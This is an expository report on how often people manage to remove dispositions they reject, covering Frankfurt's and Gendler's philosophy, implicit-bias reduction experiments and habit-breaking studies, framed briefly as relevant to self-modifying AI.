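# How often people succeed in removing dispositions they reject, and what this suggests about self-modifying AI

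## What does it mean to reject one's own disposition, and what counts as removing it?

A disposition is a standing tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way under certain conditions. For example, coffee, a quarrel or a friend's lighter makes a smoker want a cigarette, and she usually smokes one. She has this tendency even while she sleeps, just as a glass is fragile while it sits on the shelf. But she would stop wanting cigarettes if she could. Her disposition is unendorsed, which means that she judges, on reflection, that it would be better not to have it. Other examples include prejudices, nail-biting, a fear of flying and a quick temper, and psychologists and doctors have long recorded what happens when people try to get rid of them.

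People's record of removing dispositions they reject matters for AI because some arguments assume that a system able to change itself would discard dispositions it does not endorse. People are the obvious comparison, since they already reflect on their own tendencies and try to change them.

### Wanting not to want

The best-known philosophical account of the smoker's predicament is Harry Frankfurt's paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). According to Pomona College's lecture notes on the paper, Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have such a desire a second-order desire. He uses "will" to mean the first-order desire that moves a person to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving, in order to understand it, without wanting to take the drug. The smoker's wish goes further, because she wants her desire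 not to smoke to be her will. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he thinks having such volitions is essential to being a person.

Frankfurt's famous case is the unwilling addict, who, in MIT OpenCourseWare's summary, has a desire to take the drug and a desire not to take it, and wants to act on the desire not to. Frankfurt thinks this addict can say that what moves him to take the drug is "a force other than his own". He compares this addict with two others. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires but has no preference about which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition.

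All three might take the same drug on the same day, so we cannot identify an unendorsed disposition from behaviour alone. Similarly, the number of ex-smokers is not the number of people who got rid of something they rejected, since some of them liked smoking and stopped because of the price. Heyman (2017) set out to test Frankfurt's idea on patients who met the American Psychiatric Association's criteria for substance dependence.

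A common worry about the account is why the second-order wish should take priority. A person could also have desires about that wish, at a third level, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt answered first by appealing to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her "satisfaction" with her motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. The later answer makes successes harder to count, because a smoker can reach satisfaction either by losing the desire to smoke or by no longer resisting it.

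Someone can also think an attitude unreasonable and still treat it as a reason to act, as Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*. Her example is Sally, who knows that flying is safer than driving and thinks her fear of flying irrational, but drives to her holiday anyway. Sally may drive only to avoid being frightened, or she may regard the fear as an important part of who she is and so see nothing to overcome. Thinking the fear irrational is therefore not enough to make it unendorsed in the sense used here, because Sally would also have to judge that she would be better off without it.

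### Reactions that are not desires

Frankfurt's scheme is about desires, but many unwanted tendencies are not desires. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) introduces the term "alief" for a large family of these tendencies. An alief is a cluster of associations, typically a perception or thought together with a feeling and a readiness to move, that something in the person's surroundings or own mind triggers all at once. For example, visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway some 4,000 feet above the canyon floor, believe that it will hold, or they would not step onto it, but some still feel dizzy and cling to the side. Gendler says they believe the walkway is safe but "alieve" that they are dangerously high up and should get off.

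An alief can survive an explicit denial of its content. Gendler describes an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues in which people watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then themselves labeled one as sugar and the other as "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened from the second bottle, though they knew it contained sugar.

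Gendler argues that nobody can drop an alief at will, because it rests on associations formed by past experience, either the person's own or her ancestors'. The concept of alief also covers a case that the orders of desire leave out, in which a tendency conflicts with what a person believes without her wanting anything. In an example from *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Ben learns from an email that a bridge on his route is closed and realises at once that he must drive another way, yet on each of the next two days he finds himself heading for the bridge. An ex-smoker whose hand goes to an empty pocket after dinner is in much the same position.

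Some philosophers doubt that alief is a single mental state, and would explain these cases by a mixture of beliefs, desires, imaginings and perceptions. This report doesn't need to settle that dispute, which is only about how to explain the behaviour. Gendler (2008), in *Alief in Action (and Reaction)*, also defines an alief more plainly as roughly an "innate or habitual propensity" to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way, which is very close to a disposition.

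### Whose tendency is it?

*Obsessionality & compulsivity*, a paper on the experience of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), uses the clinical term ego-dystonic for a thought, impulse or behaviour that the person does not recognise as their own or that conflicts with their self-image. People with OCD have intrusive thoughts, and many feel driven to perform rituals in response. For example, a gentle parent might keep picturing an injury to the baby and check the cot twenty times a night. *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD) Types and Social Media* instead applies the term to whatever is repugnant to the person's values or inconsistent with them.

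The clinical term adds a comparison with the person's self-image. *Obsessionality & compulsivity* warns that people partly make up their self-image, so a clash with it need not reveal the truth about them. For example, a man who thinks he is generous may see his stinginess as alien to him even though he really is stingy.

The definition also does not distinguish disowning a tendency from merely being in conflict with it. Frankfurt leans towards seeing rejection as disowning. In a passage quoted in Scanlon's *Reasons and Passions* (2002), Frankfurt compares some events in a person's mind to bodily movements that merely happen to him, and holds that they are, strictly speaking, not attributable to him. Scanlon thinks this concedes too much. In his view, greed or envy that keeps arising in someone still belongs to him and still bears on a moral assessment of him, even if he disapproves of it,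 controls it and would eliminate it if he could. Scanlon imagines a husband to whom his wife's wishes never occur unprompted, and who therefore reminds himself to consider them before he commits to any plan. She would appreciate the effort but could reasonably regret that he needs to make it.

Gendler is closer to Scanlon than to Frankfurt on this, because she holds that a person whose aliefs and beliefs clash falls short of a norm of coherence, which is a criticism of the person. Killmister goes further and allows that both an unreasonable attitude and a person's alienation from it can become part of who that person is.

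The disagreement affects what counts as success. A smoker who craves cigarettes for the rest of her life but never lights one has, in Frankfurt's terms, the will she wants. The husband in Scanlon's example still has his fault, even though he never forgets to check himself. Scanlon's view seems more useful for asking whether people get rid of their tendencies, because a tendency keeps having effects whether or not the person has disowned it.

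### Four outcomes that look alike

Suppose that four smokers who want to be rid of the habit take part in a study lasting a month.

In erasure, the tendency is gone and does not return under the old conditions. Coffee and quarrels no longer make Anna want to smoke, and they still won't in five years. In override, the tendency remains, but another response or effort keeps it from showing in behaviour. Bilal still wants a cigarette after every meal, but he chews gum until the feeling passes. In avoidance, the tendency remains, but the person keeps away from the conditions that trigger it. Carla has stopped going to the pub and drinks her coffee where nobody smokes. In acceptance, the tendency remains, but the person stops rejecting it. Dev has concluded that he will always like cigarettes, no longer holds it against himself, and smokes only at weddings.

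At the end of the month, a researcher asks all four whether they have smoked in the past week. There were no weddings that week, so they all say no and are counted as successes. Asking about distress as well would identify Bilal at most, since Anna and Dev are equally at peace and Carla has encountered nothing to upset her.

Returning to the old conditions would show the differences between them. A cue is a place, time, object, person or mood that sets off a learned response, and Carla's result depends on her not meeting hers. Bilal's depends on his having effort to spare, which he may not have after a bereavement or three bad nights. Dev needs only an invitation. If Bilal or Carla starts smoking again, that is a relapse, the return of a behaviour or symptom after a period without it. A relapse suggests that the disposition was not erased, but does not prove it, because a person can learn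 the same habit twice.

Gendler considers some of the same options using an imaginary glass bridge over a chasm. She could close her eyes to cross, which suspends the alief by removing what triggers it (avoidance). She could cross with her eyes open, still shuddering, to rescue her child (override). Or she could get used to the bridge until her hesitation faded. She counts this as a real change in the alief because new associations have formed. Whether they replace the old associations or only mask them is an empirical question.

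Override can also be harmful. *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts* cites research in which people with OCD who believed they must control their thoughts turned to distraction or checking, which helped keep their symptoms going.

### What a success rate depends on

Even when the outcomes are kept separate, the same facts can give very different percentages, depending on whether success is measured per attempt, per year or over decades. Suppose, with invented figures, that every attempt to stop smoking has a 5 per cent chance of lasting success and that every smoker makes two attempts a year until one works. The success rate is then 5 per cent per attempt, just under 10 per cent per year, and about 87 per cent over twenty years (1 − 0.95⁴⁰, allowing for up to forty attempts).

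The calculation assumes that all smokers have the same chance of quitting on every attempt. Suppose instead that half have a 10 per cent chance per attempt and the other half have none. First attempts still succeed 5 per cent of the time, and the first-year rate hardly changes, but the total after twenty years falls to about 49 per cent. Researchers therefore can't work out a lifetime rate from a per-attempt rate alone, and have to follow people for decades or ask them to recall whether they quit.

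The success rate also depends on whether dropouts are counted. If 100 people start a course, 60 finish it and 30 of the finishers stop smoking, the success rate is 50 per cent among finishers and 30 per cent among starters, assuming that none of the dropouts stopped smoking.

The follow-up is the time between the end of an attempt or treatment and the measurement of its result. Its length matters because Anna, Bilal, Carla and Dev are most alike soon after the attempt ends, and the differences between them may show only later, after events such as a wedding or a bad night.

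Measuring a treatment's effect also requires a control group to estimate how many people would have changed without it. If 20 of 100 treated smokers are abstinent after a year, and 12 of 100 similar untreated smokers have also stopped, the treatment probably accounts for about 8 of the 20. Researchers should ideally assign people to the two groups at random, because people who sign up for help may differ from people who don't. People may also sign up when their problems are at their worst, and some would have improved without treatment.

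Self-reports can be wrong because people forget, flatter themselves or tell the researcher what she hopes to hear. A breath test for carbon monoxide can detect smoking they don't report, but it cannot distinguish Anna from Bilal, who differ in what they want. No such test exists for a prejudice or a bad temper, and a person who has merely grown more comfortable with the trait may report less of it.

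Many tendencies come in degrees. To study these, researchers usually compare group averages. They often report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average). If treated smokers rate their craving at 4 out of 10 on average and untreated smokers at 5, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, then d = (5 − 4) / 2 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one, so this effect is medium.

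If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69 per cent of the treated smokers crave less than the average untreated smoker, compared with 50 per cent if the treatment did nothing. The other 31 per cent crave as much or more, and even at a d of 0.8 about 21 per cent do. The one-point gap could mean that one smoker in five has lost a craving of 5 entirely and the rest have not changed, or that everyone craves slightly less and nobody has lost the craving.

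## Do attempts to reduce implicit bias last?

People may hide their prejudices from a researcher, or not know about them, so psychologists have looked for ways to measure prejudice without asking about it. Most of this research is about implicit bias, a disposition to react automatically more favourably to one group than to another, whatever one believes on reflection. For example, an interviewer who sincerely believes in racial equality may still feel slightly less at ease with Black applicants than with White ones. Implicit bias is close to what Gendler calls an alief.

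Implicit bias is a good first case for studying how well people get rid of tendencies they reject, because psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on reducing it, many with control groups.

### How response times become a score

The usual measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a computer sorting task with two response keys. In one part, the person presses one key for Black faces and unpleasant words, and the other for White faces and pleasant words. In another part, Black faces share a key with pleasant words, and White faces with unpleasant words. Someone who associates good things more readily with White people than with Black people should be faster when White faces and pleasant words share a key. Some people do the parts in the opposite order, because the order can affect the result.

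The score, called D, is the difference between the person's average response times in the two parts, divided by the standard deviation of that person's response times. It is different from the effect size d. Suppose Maya averages 700 milliseconds when White faces go with pleasant words and 840 milliseconds when Black faces do, and her response times have a standard deviation of 280 milliseconds. Her score is (840 − 700) / 280 = 0.5. A score of zero would mean she was equally fast in both parts, and a negative score would mean she was faster when Black faces went with pleasant words. Researchers usually add a time penalty for mistakes.

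The score is relative, so Maya could get 0.5 if she feels warm towards White people and neutral towards Black people, or neutral towards White people and cold towards Black people. It also depends partly on abilities unrelated to race, such as how fast she switches between tasks. A lower score is therefore some evidence of a weaker bias, but people can lower their scores in other ways.

### A contest to lower the score

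By the early 2010s psychologists had published many methods of reducing implicit bias but had rarely compared them. In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Lai, Marini and colleagues (2014) reported a contest in which research teams submitted the method they thought would work best. Each method had to run online and take about five minutes. The organisers randomly assigned volunteers to a method or to a control group that went straight to the Implicit Association Test (IAT). They tested 17,021 participants across four rounds, and teams could revise their methods between rounds.

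Eight of the 17 methods lowered IAT scores. Other accounts, including Lai's own summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, give nine out of 18 because they include a sham method that the organisers added for comparison. It taught people to fake the test by slowing down on one pairing and speeding up on the other, and it also lowered scores.

| Kind of method | Example | Successes |
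|---|---|---|
| Examples that contradict the stereotype | A story in which a Black man rescues the participant from a White attacker | 4 of 5 |
| Conditioning | A task that pairs Black faces with good words and White faces with bad ones | 2 of 2 |
| A strategy for overriding the bias | A plan to think "good" on seeing a Black face | 1 of 1 |
| Appeals to egalitarian values | Thinking about racial injustice | 1 of 5 |
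| Taking another's perspective | Imagining being the Black person in a photograph | 0 of 3 |
| Moral uplift | A video of an admirable act | 0 of 1 |
| All real methods | | 8 of 17 |
| Sham | Instructions for faking the test | 1 of 1 |

The rescue story had the largest effect (d = 0.49). In it, the participant imagines walking home from a bar at night when a White man beats him and throws him into the trunk of a car. A young Black man later knocks the attacker out. When the team made the story longer and more vivid after the first round, its effect doubled from 0.24 to 0.48. In the final round, people who had just read it scored 0.16 on average, compared with 0.42 in the control group, so even the most effective method left some of the average preference in place.

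The appeals to egalitarian values are the methods closest to simply reminding people that they reject the bias, and they did badly. Participants who thought about racial injustice scored 0.41 and 0.42 in the two rounds that included this method, while the control groups scored 0.45 and 0.43. Participants who did an exercise meant to put them in an egalitarian frame of mind averaged slightly more bias than the control group in the second round (0.51 against 0.43), and the exercise made no clear difference in the other rounds. The five-minute limit can't fully explain these results, because other methods lowered the score in the same time.

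In each round, between 26 and 34 per cent of participants did not finish, and the dropout rate differed between methods, so some of the apparent successes could have come from differences in who finished. The next experiments mostly removed this worry, because few students dropped out and the immediate effects were very similar to those in the earlier rounds.

### Two days later

Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in the second paper titled *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, retested the eight successful methods and the sham on 6,321 students, who this time took the IAT again after a delay. The delay averaged three days in the first experiment, at two universities, and about two days in the second, at 17 universities. The second experiment had more than 5,000 participants and is much more informative. In the pooled results, all nine methods lowered scores immediately, but none had a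 reliable effect after the delay.

Average scores from the second experiment show the pattern:

| Group | Before | Just after | About two days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Rescue story | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Plan to think "good" | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Appeal to multiculturalism | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Faking the test | 0.55 | −0.16 | 0.46 |

Readers of the rescue story ended 0.15 below where they began, but the control group also fell by 0.10 without any treatment, probably because scores tend to drop as people get used to the test. The remaining difference of 0.05 is small enough to be due to chance, so these results are not good evidence that the story had a lasting effect.

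A small lasting effect is still possible. The plan to think "good" came closest to showing one, with a pooled effect of d = 0.12 after the delay and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.24. Lai and colleagues had set a stricter significance threshold because they were running many tests, and they think this result is probably a false positive. For the other methods, the upper limit of the interval was between 0.09 and 0.21, so any lasting effect was small at most.

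The effects also faded quickly. Students who returned sooner showed no more benefit than those who returned later, which suggests that the effects mostly faded within a day or so. By mistake, some students in the first experiment received the link to the second session immediately, and 91 of them took that session within an hour. They were split among ten groups, and about nine people per group is too few to tell whether the effects lasted one hour or ten hours.

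The effects faded quickly partly because much of the initial success was probably override. Five of the eight real methods told participants what to think about during the test. Readers of the rescue story had to keep it in mind, and people who played a dodgeball game with Black teammates and unfair White opponents had to think "Black = Good". The one successful appeal to egalitarian values, a short text in favour of multiculturalism, came with the same instruction, so it is hard to know whether the values contributed to its effect. Two days later the participants had no reason to keep following these instructions, and their scores went back up, just as Bilal's craving would return if he ran out of gum.

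This explanation does not cover the other three methods, which gave no such instruction. Two were conditioning tasks, and in the third people practised the unfamiliar pairing using admired Black people and notorious White ones. These methods are closer to an attempt at erasure, since they are meant to build new associations. The practice task had an immediate effect of 0.40, which fell to 0.04 after the delay. The conditioning tasks had smaller immediate effects, which also disappeared.

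Many of these students seemed to reject the bias. They rated their personal motivation to respond without prejudice at an average of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they also reported a mild preference for White people when asked directly, so some of them may have partly endorsed the bias. The more motivated students had slightly lower IAT scores (the correlation was −0.09 before the methods and −0.05 at the end), and the methods did not work reliably better for them.

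### The other 492 studies

The contest tested brief methods of reducing one kind of racial bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Nearly two thirds of the studies were about attitudes between social groups, and the rest covered topics such as alcohol, food and self-esteem. The paper used network meta-analysis, which can compare two methods that were never tested in the same study, as long as each has been compared with a third.

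The average immediate effects were small. Methods that tried to weaken an association lowered scores by about 0.23 standard deviations compared with a neutral condition, and methods that gave people a goal of appearing less biased lowered them by 0.29. Affirming people's self-worth or changing their mood made no clear difference.

The true effects are probably even smaller. Statistically nonsignificant results appeared only a little over a third as often as they would have if researchers had reported everything, and the more precise studies tended to find less change.

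The studies provide very little evidence about lasting change. Only 38 samples, fewer than 7 per cent, included a measurement after the first session, and only 17 used a method that took more than one session. Lai and colleagues report an earlier count from the same project, which found 22 experiments with a delayed test. Nine showed lasting change, seven showed none and six had mixed results. That is a better record than the 2016 experiments suggest, but the published studies are a selected group, whereas Lai and colleagues committed to their analysis before collecting the data.

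In the meta-analysis, Forscher and colleagues also tested whether lowering the score changes what people do. Suppose a method lowers people's IAT scores and also makes them sit closer to a Black stranger in a waiting room. If the weaker bias caused them to sit closer, the change in scores should statistically account for the change in distance, which is called mediation. Forscher and colleagues found no sign of mediation in the 63 samples where they could test for it. Methods that directly weakened an association changed behaviour by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Six methods that threatened people's sense of identity changed behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations while hardly affecting implicit scores.

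This result is weaker than it may sound. Most of the participants were students in single-session experiments, many of the behavioural measures were hypothetical choices or stated intentions, and noisy measures can hide real mediation. But many people have recommended lowering implicit bias on the assumption that fairer behaviour would follow, and this large set of experiments does not support that assumption.

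### Training people to break the habit

Training that lasts longer than five minutes might work better. The best-known evidence for this is a 91-person experiment that Patricia Devine and colleagues published in 2012. Devine thinks of unintended bias as a habit that people can break if they are motivated, aware of it and willing to practise. Her group reported that people who took a single training session still had lower IAT scores two months later, and were more concerned about discrimination and more aware of their own bias, while the control group showed none of these changes.

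The training is a narrated slide show. It explains what implicit bias is and how it can lead to discrimination, gives participants their own IAT result, and teaches five strategies. These are to notice a stereotyped reaction and replace it with a fairer one, picture someone who contradicts the stereotype, look for information about the individual, imagine the other person's point of view, and seek more contact with Black people. Participants think of ways to use each strategy in their own lives and are told that the strategies work better with practice.

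Devine's group then repeated the experiment with 292 students, more than three times as many. *Breaking the prejudice habit* (Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues, 2017) reports their IAT scores, measured every other day for two weeks. Scores in the trained group started at an average of 0.34 and fell by about 0.011 a day, or roughly 0.15 over the two weeks. But scores fell just as fast in the control group, where students had received only their IAT result.

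The most exciting finding of the original experiment therefore did not replicate. The researchers say that it may have been a false positive, or that taking the test so often might have lowered everyone's scores through practice and hidden a real effect of the training. Both explanations are possible, but the new result is more credible because its sample was larger.

The increase in awareness did not last either. The researchers asked students how they should behave towards Black people and how they actually would, and used the gap between the answers to measure awareness. The gap grew in the trained group at first, then shrank to its original size in the second week.

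Results were better for concern about discrimination, which rose slightly in the trained group and fell slightly in the control group. The difference between the groups grew by 0.03 points a day on a ten-point scale, or about 0.4 points over two weeks, a fifth of a standard deviation. Forscher and colleagues call this effect robust. The 2012 experiment had also found it, but "robust" seems a little strong because the confidence interval for the daily increase ran from 0.000 to 0.060.

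The trained students also became better at noticing bias, or at least more likely to mention it. When they described recent thoughts and conversations about race, their odds of mentioning someone else's biased act were 2.7 times the control group's, and their odds of calling something biased or wrong were 2.5 times as high. In a smaller group recruited again two years later, the trained students were more likely to object on a public forum to an essay endorsing racial stereotyping.

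However, the trained participants did not report more interactions with Black people than the control group did, even though seeking contact was one of the five strategies. The training seems to have strengthened people's rejection of racial bias and their readiness to speak against it. Forscher and colleagues argue that this matters more for behaviour than the IAT score does, and they may be right. But the trial gives no evidence that the training weakened the bias itself, only that it changed what people think of it.

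The evidence is somewhat more encouraging for experiences that last for months. Lai and colleagues cite studies in which implicit bias fell among students who took a semester-long class on prejudice or lived with a roommate of another race. Most of these studies measured bias while the experience was still going on, so they cannot show what happened afterwards. An exception is a study of sixth-graders who learned about the music and culture of Cape Verde at school for six months. Up to two years later, they still showed less preference for light skin than children who had not taken part. If that result holds up, it is the strongest sign of lasting change in this literature, although children's attitudes may be easier to change than adults'.

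### Whose bias came back?

The 2016 experiments show that the group averages returned to their earlier levels, but not that each student had a stubborn bias that the methods reduced for a few minutes. Individual students' scores were very unstable. In the larger experiment, the correlation between students' scores before the methods and their scores two days later was only 0.25, where 1 means that all students keep the same position relative to each other and 0 means that the first score does not help predict the second.

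Suppose that a student, Tom, scores 0.98 on his first test, one standard deviation above the control group's average of 0.58. He receives no treatment and takes the test again two days later, when the control group's average is 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.42. With a correlation of 0.25 between the two tests, the best prediction for his second score is 0.48 + 0.25 × 0.42, or about 0.59. If scores follow a bell curve, his second score has a 95 per cent chance of falling between about −0.2 and 1.4. Without his first score, the range would be about −0.3 to 1.3, which is hardly wider.

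Tom also has about a 40 per cent chance of scoring below average the second time. If he scored higher than his friend Priya on the first test, he has only a 58 per cent chance of doing so again, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

This makes it almost impossible to count the people who got rid of their bias. A score below 0.15 conventionally indicates little or no preference. On the same assumptions, about one in seven people with Tom's first score would fall below 0.15 two days later without any treatment. A researcher who followed only those people might think they had lost their bias.

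Part of the instability is measurement error. Lai and colleagues suggest that the shortened IAT used in the 2016 experiments, and differences in how people responded to the methods, may have lowered the correlation. But in the habit-breaking trial, Forscher and colleagues compared two halves of the same test and found a fairly good reliability of 0.79, so error within a single sitting is probably not the main problem.

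If that figure also held for the shorter test, about 21 per cent of the variation between people's scores would be momentary noise, and about 25 per cent would be stable from one session to the next. The remaining 54 per cent would come from something that lasts for only one session, such as a mood or whatever the person has been thinking about. The shorter test is probably less reliable, which would make the noise larger and the temporary part smaller. Even so, much of what the IAT measures in one session does not look much like a standing disposition.

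*Stability and Change in Implicit Bias*, a later reanalysis of the 2016 data published in *Psychological Science*, covers 4,842 of the students. It finds that each campus's average score returned to its earlier level, but individual students' scores did not return to theirs and went up and down mostly at random. Signs of structural inequality on a campus also predicted its average score. The reanalysis concludes that the environment is stable and individual biases are fleeting, which is nearly the opposite of the usual interpretation. On this view, a student's surroundings keep bringing certain associations to mind, and a five-minute exercise cannot outweigh their influence once the student returns to them.

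The pattern of averages alone does not establish this, because fixed dispositions and a noisy test would produce the same pattern as a stable environment. If each student's bias never changed but each test added a large random error, individual scores would vary widely, as they did. Campuses in the reanalysis had about 270 students on average, so the errors would mostly cancel out and the campus averages would hold steady, which is also what happened.

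The link with structural inequality is better evidence for the environmental view, but students choose their universities and may bring their biases with them. Differences between campuses were also small, accounting for only about 1 per cent of the variation in students' scores in the original analysis. The environment might still explain why the average student everywhere favours White people on the test, since campuses share a wider culture, but that would be harder to show by comparing campuses.

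A noisy test cannot explain everything either. Each method in the larger experiment had around 500 participants, and random error hardly moves the average of a group that size, so both the drop just after the rescue story and the later rise were real. The simplest explanation is that the methods changed something temporary, such as which thoughts came to mind most easily, but did not change whatever holds the average at its usual level. That could be a lasting disposition in each person or constant reminders from outside, and is probably some of both. The habit-breaking trial weakly suggests that reminders matter, because students' scores tended to be lower at times when they were interacting with Black people more than usual. However, that was one correlation among many, and it does not show which caused which.

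Better measurement would help to settle whether implicit bias is mainly a disposition of the person or a reflection of their surroundings. With a correlation of 0.25 between sessions, the standard formula for combining repeated tests implies that a researcher would need about twelve sessions per person to reach a reliability of 0.8. Lai's research group has worked on statistical models that use repeated measurements in this way. Researchers could then follow students who move from one campus to another. Their scores should drift towards the new campus's average if the bias mainly reflects the surroundings, and stay about the same if it is mainly a disposition of the student.

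## Are broken habits erased or only overridden?

Habits are easier to track over time than implicit bias, because a person's bias score varies a lot from day to day, while anyone can see whether she still bites her nails. Psychologists also know roughly how habits form, so they can say what would have to change for one to disappear. Their evidence suggests that people who break a habit usually override it or get away from its cues, although few studies have checked later whether the old habit was still there.

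### How a cue comes to trigger a response

In *Habits*, Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006) define habits as "response dispositions" that people's surroundings trigger automatically, because the same surroundings accompanied the response in the past. Suppose Nora starts buying popcorn at the cinema because she likes the taste. Each time she reaches into the box, she is in the same kind of seat, in dim light, with trailers on the screen. Her memory slowly links these cues to the movement of her hand. After enough visits, the cues alone bring the movement to mind, and she eats if nothing opposes it.

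She need not be thinking about popcorn at the time. In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) had people report every hour what they were doing and thinking. People tended to think about something else while doing things they did almost daily in the same setting.

A habit is a learned link between a cue and a response. The link doesn't include the result, so a habit can persist after the person or animal stops wanting that result. For example, an animal that has pressed a lever for food many times will keep pressing after it has eaten its fill, or after researchers have paired the food with a toxin.

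*What is habit and how can it be used* (Gardner, Rebar and colleagues, 2024) adds that a habit produces an impulse, not the behaviour itself. Several impulses can compete, and the strongest one determines what the person does. On this view, someone can still have a habit of checking her phone and yet ignore a notification, if her intention not to look is strong enough at that moment.

### The stale popcorn experiment

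In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) tested whether people with a popcorn habit would eat popcorn they disliked. They recruited 98 people just before a film at a campus cinema and gave each a box of popcorn to eat during 15 minutes of trailers. The popcorn was either an hour old or a week old, assigned at random. Another 60 people got the same two kinds of popcorn in a campus meeting room, where they watched music videos. The researchers weighed the boxes before and after, and asked people how much they liked the popcorn and how often they ate popcorn at the cinema.

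In a second experiment, all 89 people sat in the cinema, but each box had a handle that kept one hand occupied, so some people ate with their usual hand and others with their weaker one.

People with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else. In the first experiment, the average rating was 2.7 out of 7 for stale popcorn and 3.6 for fresh. The table gives the percentage of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale, minus the percentage when it was fresh. "Strong" and "weak" mean one standard deviation above and below the average habit strength.

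| Popcorn habit | Cinema | Meeting room | Cinema, usual hand | Cinema, weaker hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −30 | −11 | −12 | 0 |
| Moderate | −20 | −17 | −1 | −6 |
| Strong | −10 | −23 | +9 | −13 |

In the cinema, people with strong habits ate about 63 per cent of their box of popcorn, and freshness made no statistically clear difference. In the meeting room, they ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh. When they used their weaker hand in the cinema, they again seemed to eat less stale popcorn than fresh. The meeting room lacked the cues that start the eating, and using the weaker hand interrupted the practised movement.

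The experiments are ingenious, but their results are not decisive. Strong-habit eaters in the cinema ate 10 points less stale popcorn than fresh, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 23 points less to 4 points more, so they may have cared about freshness after all. The key statistical tests in the two experiments gave p-values of 0.043 and 0.029, only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also recruited the meeting-room group separately, through flyers, so the two groups in the first experiment could have differed in other ways.

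Another possible explanation is that regular popcorn eaters were still pursuing a goal. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* suggests that they may want the full cinema experience, which for them includes popcorn, even bad popcorn. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* similarly suggests that people may eat popcorn for its smell, its crunch or something to do, and staleness spoils only some of these. The weaker-hand result counts somewhat against this explanation, because people who want the full cinema experience should want it whichever hand they use. However, eating with the weaker hand might spoil the experience, and the 13-point gap in that group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063).

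Other researchers have struggled to produce the same effect in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to train people until they responded out of habit. More recently, Buabang, Suddell and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Neural Correlates of Habit Expression*, trained 30 people on a task for one day and for 14 days. Longer training led to more slips, in which a practised response comes out at the wrong time. Cues can therefore probably trigger unwanted responses in people, but a habit does not leave people unable to resist them.

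### Watching for slips

The simplest way to fight a habit is to watch for it and think "don't do it". Quinn, Pascoe and colleagues (2010), in *Can't Control Yourself?*, asked students to record in a diary every time they tried not to do something, 99 of them for one week and another 33 for two. Only about one in eight of the unwanted acts were strong habits, meaning the student did them almost daily and usually in the same place, such as biting nails or staying up too late.

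Every two or three days the students rated how well each attempt had gone, from 1 (unsuccessful) to 7 (successful). Doing nothing averaged only 1.9 across all habits. For strong habits, watching for slips scored 3.8 and leaving the situation 2.8, but for strong temptations, leaving scored higher (5.0) than watching (3.9). Quinn and colleagues think people find it hard to avoid the cues for a habit because they don't know what they are. A smoker knows that cigarettes tempt her, but she may not realise that the entrance to her office makes her want one because she has taken so many breaks there.

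Even the best method for strong habits scored slightly below the middle of the scale, and the results covered only a few days. The students also chose their own methods, so they may have watched for slips on days when they were already more determined.

To test how watching for mistakes affects a habit, Quinn and colleagues created habits in the laboratory. Sixty-five students repeatedly saw the word "knee" with the fragment "b_n_", which usually stood for "bend" but sometimes for another word, such as "bone". They then studied short lists of word pairs and had to complete each fragment with the word from the latest list. When that word was "bone", they had to resist "bend". Students told to watch for mistakes resisted the practised word 71 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those given no advice and 60 per cent for those told to focus on success.

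A simple model separates the student's control from the strength of the habit. R is the chance that she recalls the word from the latest list, and H is the chance that habit supplies "bend" when she does not. If the list had "bend", she says "bend" with probability R + (1 − R)H. If the list had "bone", she wrongly says "bend" with probability (1 − R)H. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives R, and dividing the second by 1 − R gives H.

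Watching raised R from 36 to 50 per cent, while H showed no reliable change and averaged 63 per cent for strongly practised words. According to the model, errors on these words should fall from about 40 per cent (0.64 × 0.63) to about 32 per cent (0.50 × 0.63), even though the habit is as strong as before. This would fit override, but the instructions also told students to anticipate which words would be hard to remember, so some of them may have memorised the lists better. A single session is also too short to show whether months of resisting a habit would weaken it.

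### Planning another response

An if-then plan sets in advance a new response to an old cue, such as "if I sit down with my coffee, I will pick up the crossword instead of a cigarette". The plan to think "good" on seeing a Black face, which briefly lowered implicit bias scores, was one such plan. Quinn and colleagues cite work by Thomas Webb and others which found that these plans are not very successful against strong habits. In a small trial by Richard Koestner and colleagues, 59 students with New Year's resolutions either made if-then plans, reflected on their reasons for wanting to change, or did neither. After a month the three groups had done about equally well, though with around 20 students in each, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

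Habit reversal training adds practice with a therapist. Nathan Azrin and Gregory Nunn introduced it in 1973 for nervous habits and tics, and therapists also use it for hair-pulling and nail-biting. The person learns to notice the urge or the first part of the movement, then does something physically incompatible with the movement until the urge passes. For example, a nail-biter might clench her fists for a minute whenever her hand starts towards her mouth.

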